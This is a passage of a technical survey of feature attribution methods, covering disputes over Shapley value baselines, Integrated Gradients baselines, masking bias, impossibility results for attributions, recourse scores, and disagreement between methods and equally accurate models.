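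Engineered features make inputs outside the data distribution hard to avoid. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but interventional averaging will pair them with other values, such as −1. The training data contains no rows like that, so the model's output there reveals little about what it learned, but that output still enters the scores. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, makes the same objection and warns that interventional scores can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. Using inputs outside the data distribution also leaves the scores open to deliberate manipulation.

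### The dispute over the right average

Janzing and colleagues use the theory of causation to argue for interventional averaging. They distinguish observing a feature from setting it. Observing that an applicant has a high income also tells us something about her rent, but typing a high income into the model's input field doesn't change the rent field. They treat the model as a physical system in which the inputs cause the output, and argue that a feature's contribution is the effect of setting its input while leaving the others at their usual distribution. This requires no assumptions about what causes what outside the computer. On their account, the average that Kernel SHAP used as an approximation is the correct one, and attempts to bring it closer to the conditional definition make it worse.

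In the opposing argument, an unknown feature is a gap in someone's knowledge, so anyone who knows the income should use it when guessing the rent. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites work by Aas, Jullum and others arguing that only conditional averaging is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is persuasive if the score is meant to measure information, but it does not answer Janzing and colleagues, who ask what the program does with its inputs.

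Conditional averages are also hard to obtain. Each of the $2^d$ sets of known features has its own distribution for the rest, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes these distributions as typically unknown. Computing the averages directly from the training data can fail completely. If a patient shares no exact value with anyone else, learning any one feature leaves only that patient in the average. The first feature learned therefore gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the overall average. Each feature is equally likely to be first, so they all get the same score whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would produce this result. They tried counting patients with similar values as matches, but the scores then depended on how similar the values had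 to be.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averages a catch-22, and also describe a problem with duplicate features. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if an applicant passes two checks, A and B, and 0 otherwise, and that half of all applicants pass each check independently. For an applicant who passes both, the average output is 1/4 with neither check known, 1/2 with one known and 1 with both known, so A and B score 3/8 each. Suppose we then add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, such as the same salary check in another currency. The conditional scores become 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A now scores two and a half times as much as B, and B and C together score 1/3, less than B scored alone, although the model's predictions have not changed. If B were a sensitive feature and C a harmless-looking copy, two audits of the same model would give B different scores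 if only one of them included C.

One proposed solution is to count only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy gets no credit if the original caused it. Kumar and colleagues accept that this solves the duplicate problem, but they consider the need for prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. Two analysts who disagree about what causes what will get different scores.

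Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average is a sensible comparison. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and Shapley values explain why the model gave this output rather than the average output. But there may be no case that produces the average output. In the copied-feature example, the average is 1/2, but every real case gives 0 or 1. For models that multiply features, the average can also make the scores uninformative. If $f = x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent with averages of zero, each scores 50 at the input $(1, 100)$, because the expected product is zero unless both features are known. If both averages were 1, the scores would be 0 and 99.

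Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces the averages with a single baseline input. They argue that the uniqueness theorem means little when it can be used to justify so many different scores, and they prove a new uniqueness result for their version. They also object that averaging can break symmetry. If a model adds two features that both equal 2, but the first averages 1.9 and the second 1.5, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5 although the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues find this result sensible, because the second value is further from its average and does more to make the case unusual. A single baseline makes the comparison explicit, but someone still has to choose it, and the scores still depend on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may never occur.

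Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that neither average is right in general and that the choice should depend on the use. For loan applicants, they favour interventional averaging. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each type of score, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the output would change if the feature were set to its average.

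Their second experiment favours conditional averaging. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The model they trained tended to pick one gene from each group of correlated genes. Conditional averaging spread credit across each group, so it recovered more of those 40 genes. They also note that a different training penalty makes the model spread its weights over correlated genes, so a biologist could change the model instead of the scoring method.

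The distinction that Chen and colleagues draw between the model and the data is the most useful guide in this dispute, because a user can apply it to decide which error matters. An applicant contesting a decision needs to know what the bank's program did with her entries, so a nonzero score for an entry it never read is an error. A researcher looking for genes to test cares little which of two correlated genes the program used. But the distinction does not solve either method's technical problem. The applicant's scores may still depend on impossible inputs, and the researcher's on an estimated distribution.

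### When the baseline hides a feature

Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that already has its baseline value, however much the model depends on it, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. For example, a skin-cancer model might take the brightness of two pixels as input, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its output is $4(1 - x_1) + x_2$, where $x_1$ is a pixel on a mole and $x_2$ is a pixel on the surrounding skin, so a dark mole raises the output sharply. For a black mole on white skin, the input is $(0, 1)$ and the output is 5.

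| Baseline | Output at baseline | Mole pixel | Skin pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, $(0, 0)$ | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| grey, $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| white, $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Each row satisfies completeness, but the mole gets no credit with the black baseline, a common default for images. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin-cancer images for this reason. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example with tabular data. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar level of zero would receive no importance, although that level would be fatal.

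Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself. The black baseline fails this check here, since the output there is 4. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that the rule is wrong in general, because some models, such as an object detector that outputs the coordinates of a box, have no neutral output. The paper allows any baseline, as long as the reader takes the scores to explain only the difference from it. This is correct, but it leaves users to work out which difference they care about.

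### Substitute baselines and their limits

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline. One is the valid image furthest from the input, made by setting each pixel to whichever extreme value is more distant. No pixel matches its baseline, but this image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy of the input is more intuitive, but it gives higher scores to edges and fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise doesn't have this bias, but some pixels will match their baseline by chance and receive no attribution.

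Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces these accidents. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues (2019) propose in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draws the baselines from the dataset so that no single colour is automatically unimportant. Sturmfels and colleagues question whether this solves the problem, because the user must now choose a distribution. With a linear model, a feature at its dataset average would still score zero, as the loan applicant's average income did under SHAP.

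Using the average case as a single baseline has the same weakness. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients, with the mean state as baseline, to a model of the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solutions loop around two lobes. The method gave all three variables little importance near the centre of the system. The paper also cautions that the mean state of a system with many variables may never occur.

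A more ambitious proposal in medical imaging is to use a realistic image of the same patient without the disease as the baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if such an image has a neutral prediction and differs from the original only in the features that cause the prediction, those features get all the credit, because every other feature equals its baseline value and so scores zero. Constructing a perfect baseline would require already knowing the causal features, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for images that a generator produces without that knowledge.

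The baseline can also change how well an attribution method scores on an evaluation metric. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 images using a metric called DiffID, on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The scores of the paper's own method, which follows a different path from baseline to input, varied much less, and its best result came from the black image, the worst baseline for Integrated Gradients.

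### What masking does to predictions

LIME, SHAP and other methods that switch features off also need a baseline every time they run the model. They usually replace the missing parts with black patches, placeholder words or average values, and assume that this removes information without adding any. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that this assumption can fail. In their example, a classifier correctly reported a tumour on a full brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible.

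Blacking out more of the scan made the classifier err increasingly towards "healthy", even when the masking avoided the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. Researchers call this missingness bias. It distorts attributions because covering a patch with black can itself push the classifier towards "healthy", which makes the patch appear to be evidence for a tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and clean inputs. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. It can miss some errors that masking causes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

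Earlier remedies included filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the model on masked inputs and redesigning it to accept missing parts. MCal, a method from Sridhar and colleagues, takes much less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its output. If $z$ is the list of raw class scores for a masked input, MCal replaces it with $Wz + b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the adjusted prediction matches the model's prediction on the clean input as closely as possible. With four classes, this requires fitting 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so standard optimisation finds the best correction of this form. Because the bias from masking depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

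In tests on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, MCal reduced the measured bias. It often did better than retraining the model when it used a separate correction for each masking rate, but usually did worse when it used a single correction for all rates. On two of the tabular datasets, built-in support for missing values made the bias worse.

The calibration also changed the attributions. On brain scans, LIME tended to give less weight to patches at the image border, where tumours are less likely. In an exam question given to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, "hematuria" (blood in the urine, an informative symptom in that case) gained importance and the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. These are selected examples, and Sridhar and colleagues say the language-model results still need validation by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness.

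They also report better sufficiency on the brain scans for both LIME and SHAP, meaning that the model's confidence fell less when they kept only the top-ranked patches. Part of that gain may come from the calibration itself, which trains the output to recover the original prediction from an incomplete image. This would tend to reduce the fall for any ranking, good or bad. The new attributions also describe the calibrated model, so a hospital that keeps using the original would have explanations of a model that responds differently to masked scans.

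## What attributions cannot reveal about a model's response to changes

The failures described so far came from a particular value function or baseline, so a better choice might have avoided them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for questions such as whether a better credit score would lower the loan applicant's estimated risk. If the model comes from a moderately rich class, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing on such questions. The peer-reviewed version of their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

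### The question as a hypothesis test

The theorem treats the applicant's question as a choice between two hypotheses. Under $H_0$, a slightly better credit score would not lower her estimated risk, and under $H_1$ it would. She sees the attribution $\phi(f)$ but not the model $f$, and she applies a rule $h$ to the attribution. Let $h(\phi(f))$ be the probability that the rule picks $H_1$. For a deterministic rule, such as "pick $H_1$ if the credit score's attribution is positive", this probability is 0 or 1.

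Sensitivity is the probability of picking $H_1$ when $H_1$ is true, and specificity is the probability of picking $H_0$ when $H_0$ is true. Many different models satisfy each hypothesis, so the theorem uses the worst case of each:

$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr],$$

where inf stands for the lowest value over all the models in question. The result is that, for every rule $h$,

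$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

If a rule detects $H_1$ at least 90 per cent of the time for every model that satisfies $H_1$, it is right at most about 10 per cent of the time for some models that satisfy $H_0$. The applicant could do just as well by ignoring the attribution and picking $H_1$ at random with 90 per cent probability.

The result requires two assumptions. The first is that the hypotheses concern the model's behaviour close to the input, while the baseline also includes values further away. The second is that the model class is rich enough for a model to behave one way near the input and almost any way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere.

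### Same attribution, opposite slopes

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, with input $x = 1$ and a baseline that is $+0.8$ or $-0.8$ with equal chance. The prediction is $f(1) = 0$. The model outputs $0.64 - 0.8 = -0.16$ at the first baseline and $0.64 + 0.8 = 1.44$ at the second, an average of $0.64$. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$. But the slope of $f$ is $2x - 1$, which is $+1$ at the input, so a small increase in the feature raises the output despite the negative attribution.

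The score averages two differences in output. The model's output at the input is $0.16$ higher than at $0.8$, which agrees with the slope, but $1.44$ lower than at $-0.8$. The second difference is larger, so the score is negative.

The straight line $g(x) = 0.64 - 0.64x$ also predicts 0 at the input, averages 0.64 over the baseline and gets an attribution of $-0.64$, but its slope is $-0.64$. Someone who knows only the first three numbers cannot tell $f$ from $g$, and so cannot tell whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Other quadratics with the same three numbers can have any other slope at the input.

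The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Linearity and completeness then determine the attribution of each feature $j$ from its own function $f_j$:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value in the baseline. The formula contains the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, but no slope. Take one model that satisfies $H_0$ and another that satisfies $H_1$, and leave both unchanged near the input. Then adjust their outputs further away until the two attributions are equal. The rule $h$ gets the same numbers from both models, so it picks $H_1$ with the same probability $p$ for each. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which gives the theorem.

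This limitation applies to Integrated Gradients even though the method adds up slopes. For a function of one feature, adding up the slopes between two points gives the difference between the function's values at those points, whatever its values in between. The slope at the input is only one of many in the sum, so it cannot be recovered from the total.

Even for a simple model, an attribution can have the opposite sign to the model's slope. With the input and baseline above, the four polynomials $x^2 + x$, $x^2 - x$, $-x^2 + x$ and $-x^2 - x$ have attributions of 1.36, $-0.64$, 0.64 and $-1.36$, and slopes of 3, 1, $-1$ and $-3$. The sign is wrong for the second and third. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple class of polynomials the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Their proof, in an appendix, assumes without saying so that the baseline has mean zero. This is a mild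 restriction if the baseline is the dataset and the analyst has standardised the features, as is common, but the bound may not hold for other baselines. With a single baseline of 0.8, for instance, the attribution for $x^2 - x$ is $+0.16$, which has the right sign.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks, recourse and spurious-feature detection. Recourse means giving people a way to change a decision about them, so the user needs to know which direction a feature moves the output. In spurious-feature detection, the user suspects that the model relies on something it should ignore, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, and wants to know whether it affects the output.

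On the second task, an attribution can understate or overstate the model's sensitivity to a feature. With the same input and baseline as before, $f(x) = x^2 - 0.36x$ gets an attribution of exactly zero, because its output at the input and its average over the baseline are both 0.64. But its slope at the input is 1.64, so an auditor who took the zero to mean that the feature has no effect would miss a strong dependence. In the earlier example, $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the attribution is 1, but small changes to the feature have no effect.

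These models were invented for convenience, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary trained networks behave like them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested both tasks on eight datasets, including tables and images. They trained ten networks for each dataset, took 20 test examples, and compared the attributions with 40 thresholds. With a low threshold, a rule often returns "yes", which raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity. A high threshold has the opposite effect. Plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for all the thresholds gives an ROC curve, on which random guessing follows the diagonal.

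The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often ran close to that diagonal. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input) did better in some of the tests. None of these three satisfies completeness in general, so the theorem does not cover them. The paper does not report the area under each curve, which would summarise a method's performance in one number, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were overall. Still, nobody had designed these networks to defeat an attribution method, so the results are evidence that the problem also occurs outside the proof.

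The tests favoured methods that look only at the neighbourhood of the input, because the questions were about that neighbourhood. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including all five of these, approximate the model with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. A gradient uses a very small neighbourhood, while Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP also use points between the input and a baseline that may be far away. The tests therefore don't show that gradients are better explanations in general. For example, the gradient of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change but wrongly suggests that $x$ did nothing to raise the output from its baseline.

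### How far the theorem reaches

By the theorem, a rule must fail on some models in the class, but it may still work if those models can be excluded. Linear models are the clearest case, because dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average gives its weight, unless that difference is zero. Even for linear models, the sign of the SHAP value alone is a poor guide to how the output will change. A feature with a weight of 2 that is 3 below its average has a SHAP value of $-6$, yet increasing it raises the output.

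Knowing a feature's weight also doesn't settle whether the feature is relevant outside the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose a blood test measures a disease marker plus some noise from the instrument, and a second reading measures the noise alone. A good linear model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading has a weight of $-1$, although by itself it carries no information about the disease. The score is accurate about the model, which does respond to that reading, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the score that the reading is a sign of disease.

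The proof can also fail when a model's output is bounded, because it shifts the average by changing the model's outputs far from the input. If only 1 per cent of the baseline lies that far away, shifting the average by 1 requires changing the outputs there by 100, which is impossible for a model whose output is a probability. A baseline concentrated around the input therefore makes the attribution more informative about small changes, but less informative about the difference between this applicant and the average one, which is what SHAP users usually want explained.

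Models that are additive, meaning sums of one-feature functions, may look like a safe choice because each feature's effect can be drawn as a separate curve. But the proof above used only additive models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach the same conclusion by a different route. They ask whether an explanation tells the recipient anything about the model that she could not already infer from its prediction. Let $F_{\text{predict}}$ be the set of models that she considers possible and that make the observed prediction at $x_0$, the input she wants explained. Let $F_{\text{explain}}$ be the smaller set of models that also give the observed explanation. An explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, where the complexity of a set $F$ is

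$$R_n(F) = E\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are random inputs, each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the sup is the best fit to these random labels by any model in $F$. If the models in $F_{\text{explain}}$ can fit random labels as well as those in $F$, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model behaves on other inputs.

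By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The interventional SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. Randomly drawn inputs almost never share one if the features are continuous. A deep enough tree can surround each randomly drawn input with a tiny region and output any label there, while the rest of the tree produces whatever SHAP scores the recipient has seen. Günther and colleagues prove the same for additive models whose one-feature functions are deep trees. In such models, SHAP recovers each function's exact contribution at $x_0$, but this puts no useful limit on its contribution at any other value of the feature. For trees of limited depth, SHAP scores are informative when $n$ is large enough.

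The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover gradients, but they have a similar problem. A gradient gives the exact slope at the input, but a differentiable function can change direction a tiny distance away. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with functions that stay close to a straight line but have tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at any point is the slope of the ripple there, which can have the opposite sign to the slope of the line. They prove that gradients are uninformative over the class of all differentiable functions, and that limiting the steepness alone doesn't help. Gradients become informative if the rate at which the slope can change is also limited.

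Another option is to add information to the explanation. For models of limited steepness, the gradient becomes informative if the developer also states that it varies only slowly within a given radius of the applicant. The recipient then has to trust the developer or check the claim.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations without such assurances are "meaningless", which is a stronger claim than they prove. Training does not choose at random from all possible trees, and someone who knows how a model was built may have good reason to exclude the strangest ones. "Informative" is a weak requirement, because even a small reduction in complexity counts, so the positive results don't guarantee that a SHAP score from a shallow tree will answer a particular question. The proofs do establish that an assumption about the model's simplicity has to come from somewhere other than the score.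 All of these results concern a single model, whereas *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on feature rankings when features are collinear.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They report that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For the loan applicant, the bank would enter several better credit scores, keep her other details the same and see whether the estimated risk falls. The answer does not depend on a baseline, although someone still has to decide which changes to try.

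Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned this idea into a score for lending. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants a list of "principal reasons", and many produce the list from the highest SHAP or LIME scores. A feature's responsiveness score is instead the share of permitted changes to it that would get the applicant approved. In one of their examples, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

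Cheon and colleagues compared the methods on three public credit datasets, using explanations that named up to four features. The table gives their results for logistic regression as percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | Could get approved by changing one feature | SHAP names such a feature | LIME names such a feature | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 29.7 |
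| German credit | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 34.9 |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 | 66.9 |

On HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit lines, 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations named no feature that would have helped by itself. Most of these failures were unavoidable, because 36.8 per cent of the refused applicants needed to change at least two features together and 22.2 per cent could not get approved by any permitted change. Among applicants who could have been approved by changing one feature, SHAP found such a feature for a little over half. On the German dataset it found none, and removing unchangeable features such as age from the list solved less than half of the problem.

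The impossibility theorem does not explain these failures either, because logistic regression is a linear model followed by a fixed conversion to a probability. SHAP does not account for whether the applicant can change a feature, or whether the largest change she could make would get her over the approval threshold.

With more flexible models, one number may not be enough to answer a recourse question. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99 per cent of her available credit. An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, would approve her if she reduced this to 66 per cent, refuse her at 55 per cent, and approve her again below 50.4 per cent. Even a responsiveness score would not show this pattern, because it gives only the share of changes that work, but the individual queries used to compute the score would.

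The number of model runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is and how many features may change at once. If 1 per cent of the permitted changes would lead to approval, 299 random trials have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cheon and colleagues used 500 trials per feature, so that if none succeeded, they could be 99 per cent confident that the true share was no more than 1 per cent. For the 23,459 refused applicants in that experiment, this comes to almost 12 million runs for every feature tested, which is easily manageable with a tree model but might not be with a large neural network. Testing combinations takes many more runs. Trying ten values of one feature takes ten runs, while trying every combination of ten values for five features takes 100,000. On HELOC, more than a third of the refused applicants needed a combination.

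Queries can also use impossible inputs. Someone who lengthens her account history by three years will also be three years older, so a query that changes only the account history describes a person who cannot exist. Cheon and colleagues require the permitted changes to respect such links and other rules, such as that the number of late payments must be whole. Writing these rules requires knowledge of the application, and leaving one out can make a feature look more useful than it is.

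The bank can run its own model as often as it likes, but an outsider may have only the decisions and explanations the bank has already issued. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an independent auditor or a group of users who pool these answers and check them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, so every method of checking needs some minimum number of queries.

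## Why rankings differ between methods and between equally accurate models

Direct queries answer one question at a time, but many users still want a single ranking of the features. That ranking can depend on which method they use and on which of two equally accurate models they apply it to.

### When methods disagree about one model

Krishna and colleagues named the first of these the disagreement problem. They and later researchers measure it by comparing two lists of scores, usually ordered by absolute size:

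- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that both lists have in common.
- Sign agreement is the share of the top k that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Rank agreement is the share of the top k that both lists put in the same position.
- Rank correlation compares the whole order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

In the loan example, one method gave +11 points to debt, +9 to credit score and −2 to income. Suppose a second method gives +6, +10 and +2. For the top two features, the overlap and the sign agreement are both 1, but the rank agreement is 0 because debt and credit score swap places. Spearman's rank correlation over all three features is 0.5. A claim that two methods "agree" therefore means little without the measure and k, the number of top features compared.

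*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) reproduces the disagreement on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, then investigates its causes in simulated data, where each feature's true effect is known. One simulated outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. For a model that has learned this formula perfectly and an input with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.5$, gradient times input gives the two features scores of 1 and 2.5, because it implicitly compares the input with zero. Integrated Gradients with the average input as baseline gives them 1 and 0.5, and the plain gradient gives 1 to both. The first method ranks $X_2$ higher, the second ranks $X_1$ higher, and the third ranks them equally, although all three are correct about the model.

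In the main simulations, Koenen and Wright trained neural networks on 12 features whose effects add up, and repeated this 200 times. For each feature, they correlated its scores over 1,000 test inputs with its true effects. With standardised inputs, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods all tracked the true effects closely. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones, and plain gradients did badly throughout. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods.

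Their design made that conclusion likely. In an additive model, completeness and linearity determine each feature's score once the baseline is chosen. Changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged but can move the feature up or down the ranking. Methods with these two properties therefore give different scores almost only when their baselines differ. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their data had no interactions or correlated features. With interactions, methods can give different scores even from the same baseline, as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

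Another experiment used 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and tested whether each method ranked those ten highest. Plain gradients were the worst at recovering contributions, but they separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly when the effects were linear. A feature's slope shows that it matters even when it contributes nothing to the prediction, as with the loan applicant's average income. The best method therefore depends on whether the user wants to know what produced a particular output or which features the model uses at all.

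### When equally accurate models disagree

A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Correlated features make such sets large. Suppose the true outcome is $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The models $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $f' = x_1 + 2x_2$ rank the features in opposite orders, but they are equally accurate, because each misses the outcome by half the difference between the features. If the features' correlation is 0.9, they rarely differ much, so each model's mean squared error is only 0.05, against a variance of 8.55 in the outcome. If the features were uncorrelated, the error would be 0.5, against a variance of 4.5.

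*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a theorem about rankings of overall importance, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. It considers three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

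Here, a "faithful" ranking matches the attribution scores, which may misrepresent the model. Calling a ranking "complete" does not mean that the attributions sum to a total.

The theorem is that no ranking has all three properties if the class contains two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders.

1. The average absolute scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in the ratio 2 to 1 under $f$ and 1 to 2 under $f'$.
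2. A complete ranking must put one of the features first. Suppose it is $x_1$.
3. A stable ranking then puts $x_1$ first for $f'$ as well.
4. A faithful ranking must put $x_2$ first for $f'$, which is a contradiction. Starting with $x_2$ leads to the same contradiction with $f$.

The same steps work for the scores of a single prediction. The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the practical question is how often retraining reverses a ranking. For two features with interchangeable roles, the paper argues from symmetry that a training procedure that treats them alike is equally likely to rank either one first, so two independently trained models disagree half the time. This argument doesn't depend on correlation, although the paper lists zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem. Two uncorrelated features with exactly equal effects would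 also swap places half the time, though usually by smaller margins.

The figure of one half also assumes that the training data are as likely to favour one feature as the other. If a bank retrains on the same data with new random seeds, a chance pattern in the data can give one feature a lasting advantage. This may be why single models in one of the paper's simulations reversed the ranking of correlated pairs only 16 to 19 per cent of the time. On a breast cancer dataset, the rate reached 48 per cent for one pair. The paper also reports unstable attributions in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

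A clear difference in the features' effects can make their ranking stable, but the evidence on how large it must be is inconsistent. In one experiment at a correlation of 0.9, 48 per cent of comparisons still flipped when the two coefficients differed by 0.2. In a finer sweep at the same correlation, none flipped at that difference.

### How large the differences get

The paper also estimates how far a model exaggerates one of two similar features. In gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, the first feature chosen absorbs the signal that the two share. At correlation $\rho$, the other has only a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of its variance left to offer. With $T$ trees, the paper therefore assumes $T/(2 - \rho^2)$ splits on the first feature and $(1 - \rho^2)T/(2 - \rho^2)$ on the second. For 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, these come to about 84 and 16. If attributions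 are proportional to splits, their ratio is

$$\frac{\phi_1}{\phi_2} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2},$$

which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The measured ratios of splits, from models of 100 trees, behave differently.

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
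| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The formula overstates the ratio several times over at high correlations, where it is supposed to matter most, partly because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. A corrected formula, $1/(1 - \alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ about 0.6, fits the trees with one split much better, but it rises only to 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

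For lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets some to zero, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation. This result assumes that lasso always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group, but lasso often keeps two moderately correlated features when both have real effects. For random forests, whose trees are trained independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, according to an informal argument.

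*The Attribution Impossibility* is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers and has not been peer-reviewed. They checked their deductions in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean accepted 305 theorems and lemmas, about 80 of which have multi-step proofs, and the process exposed two inconsistencies in the original assumptions. The core theorem requires only that models with opposite rankings exist. The formula for boosting has much weaker support, because the researchers assumed its two split counts as axioms. Lean confirmed that dividing one count by the other gives the stated ratio, but it could not confirm that real boosted trees split that way.

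### Averaging across models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. The analyst keeps the deployed model but trains several others with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each one, and averages the results. In the simulation where single models reversed 16 to 19 per cent of correlated pairs, averages over 25 models reversed 3 to 4 per cent. An alternative that left features with overlapping confidence intervals unranked had fewer reversals, 0.2 to 3.1 per cent, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

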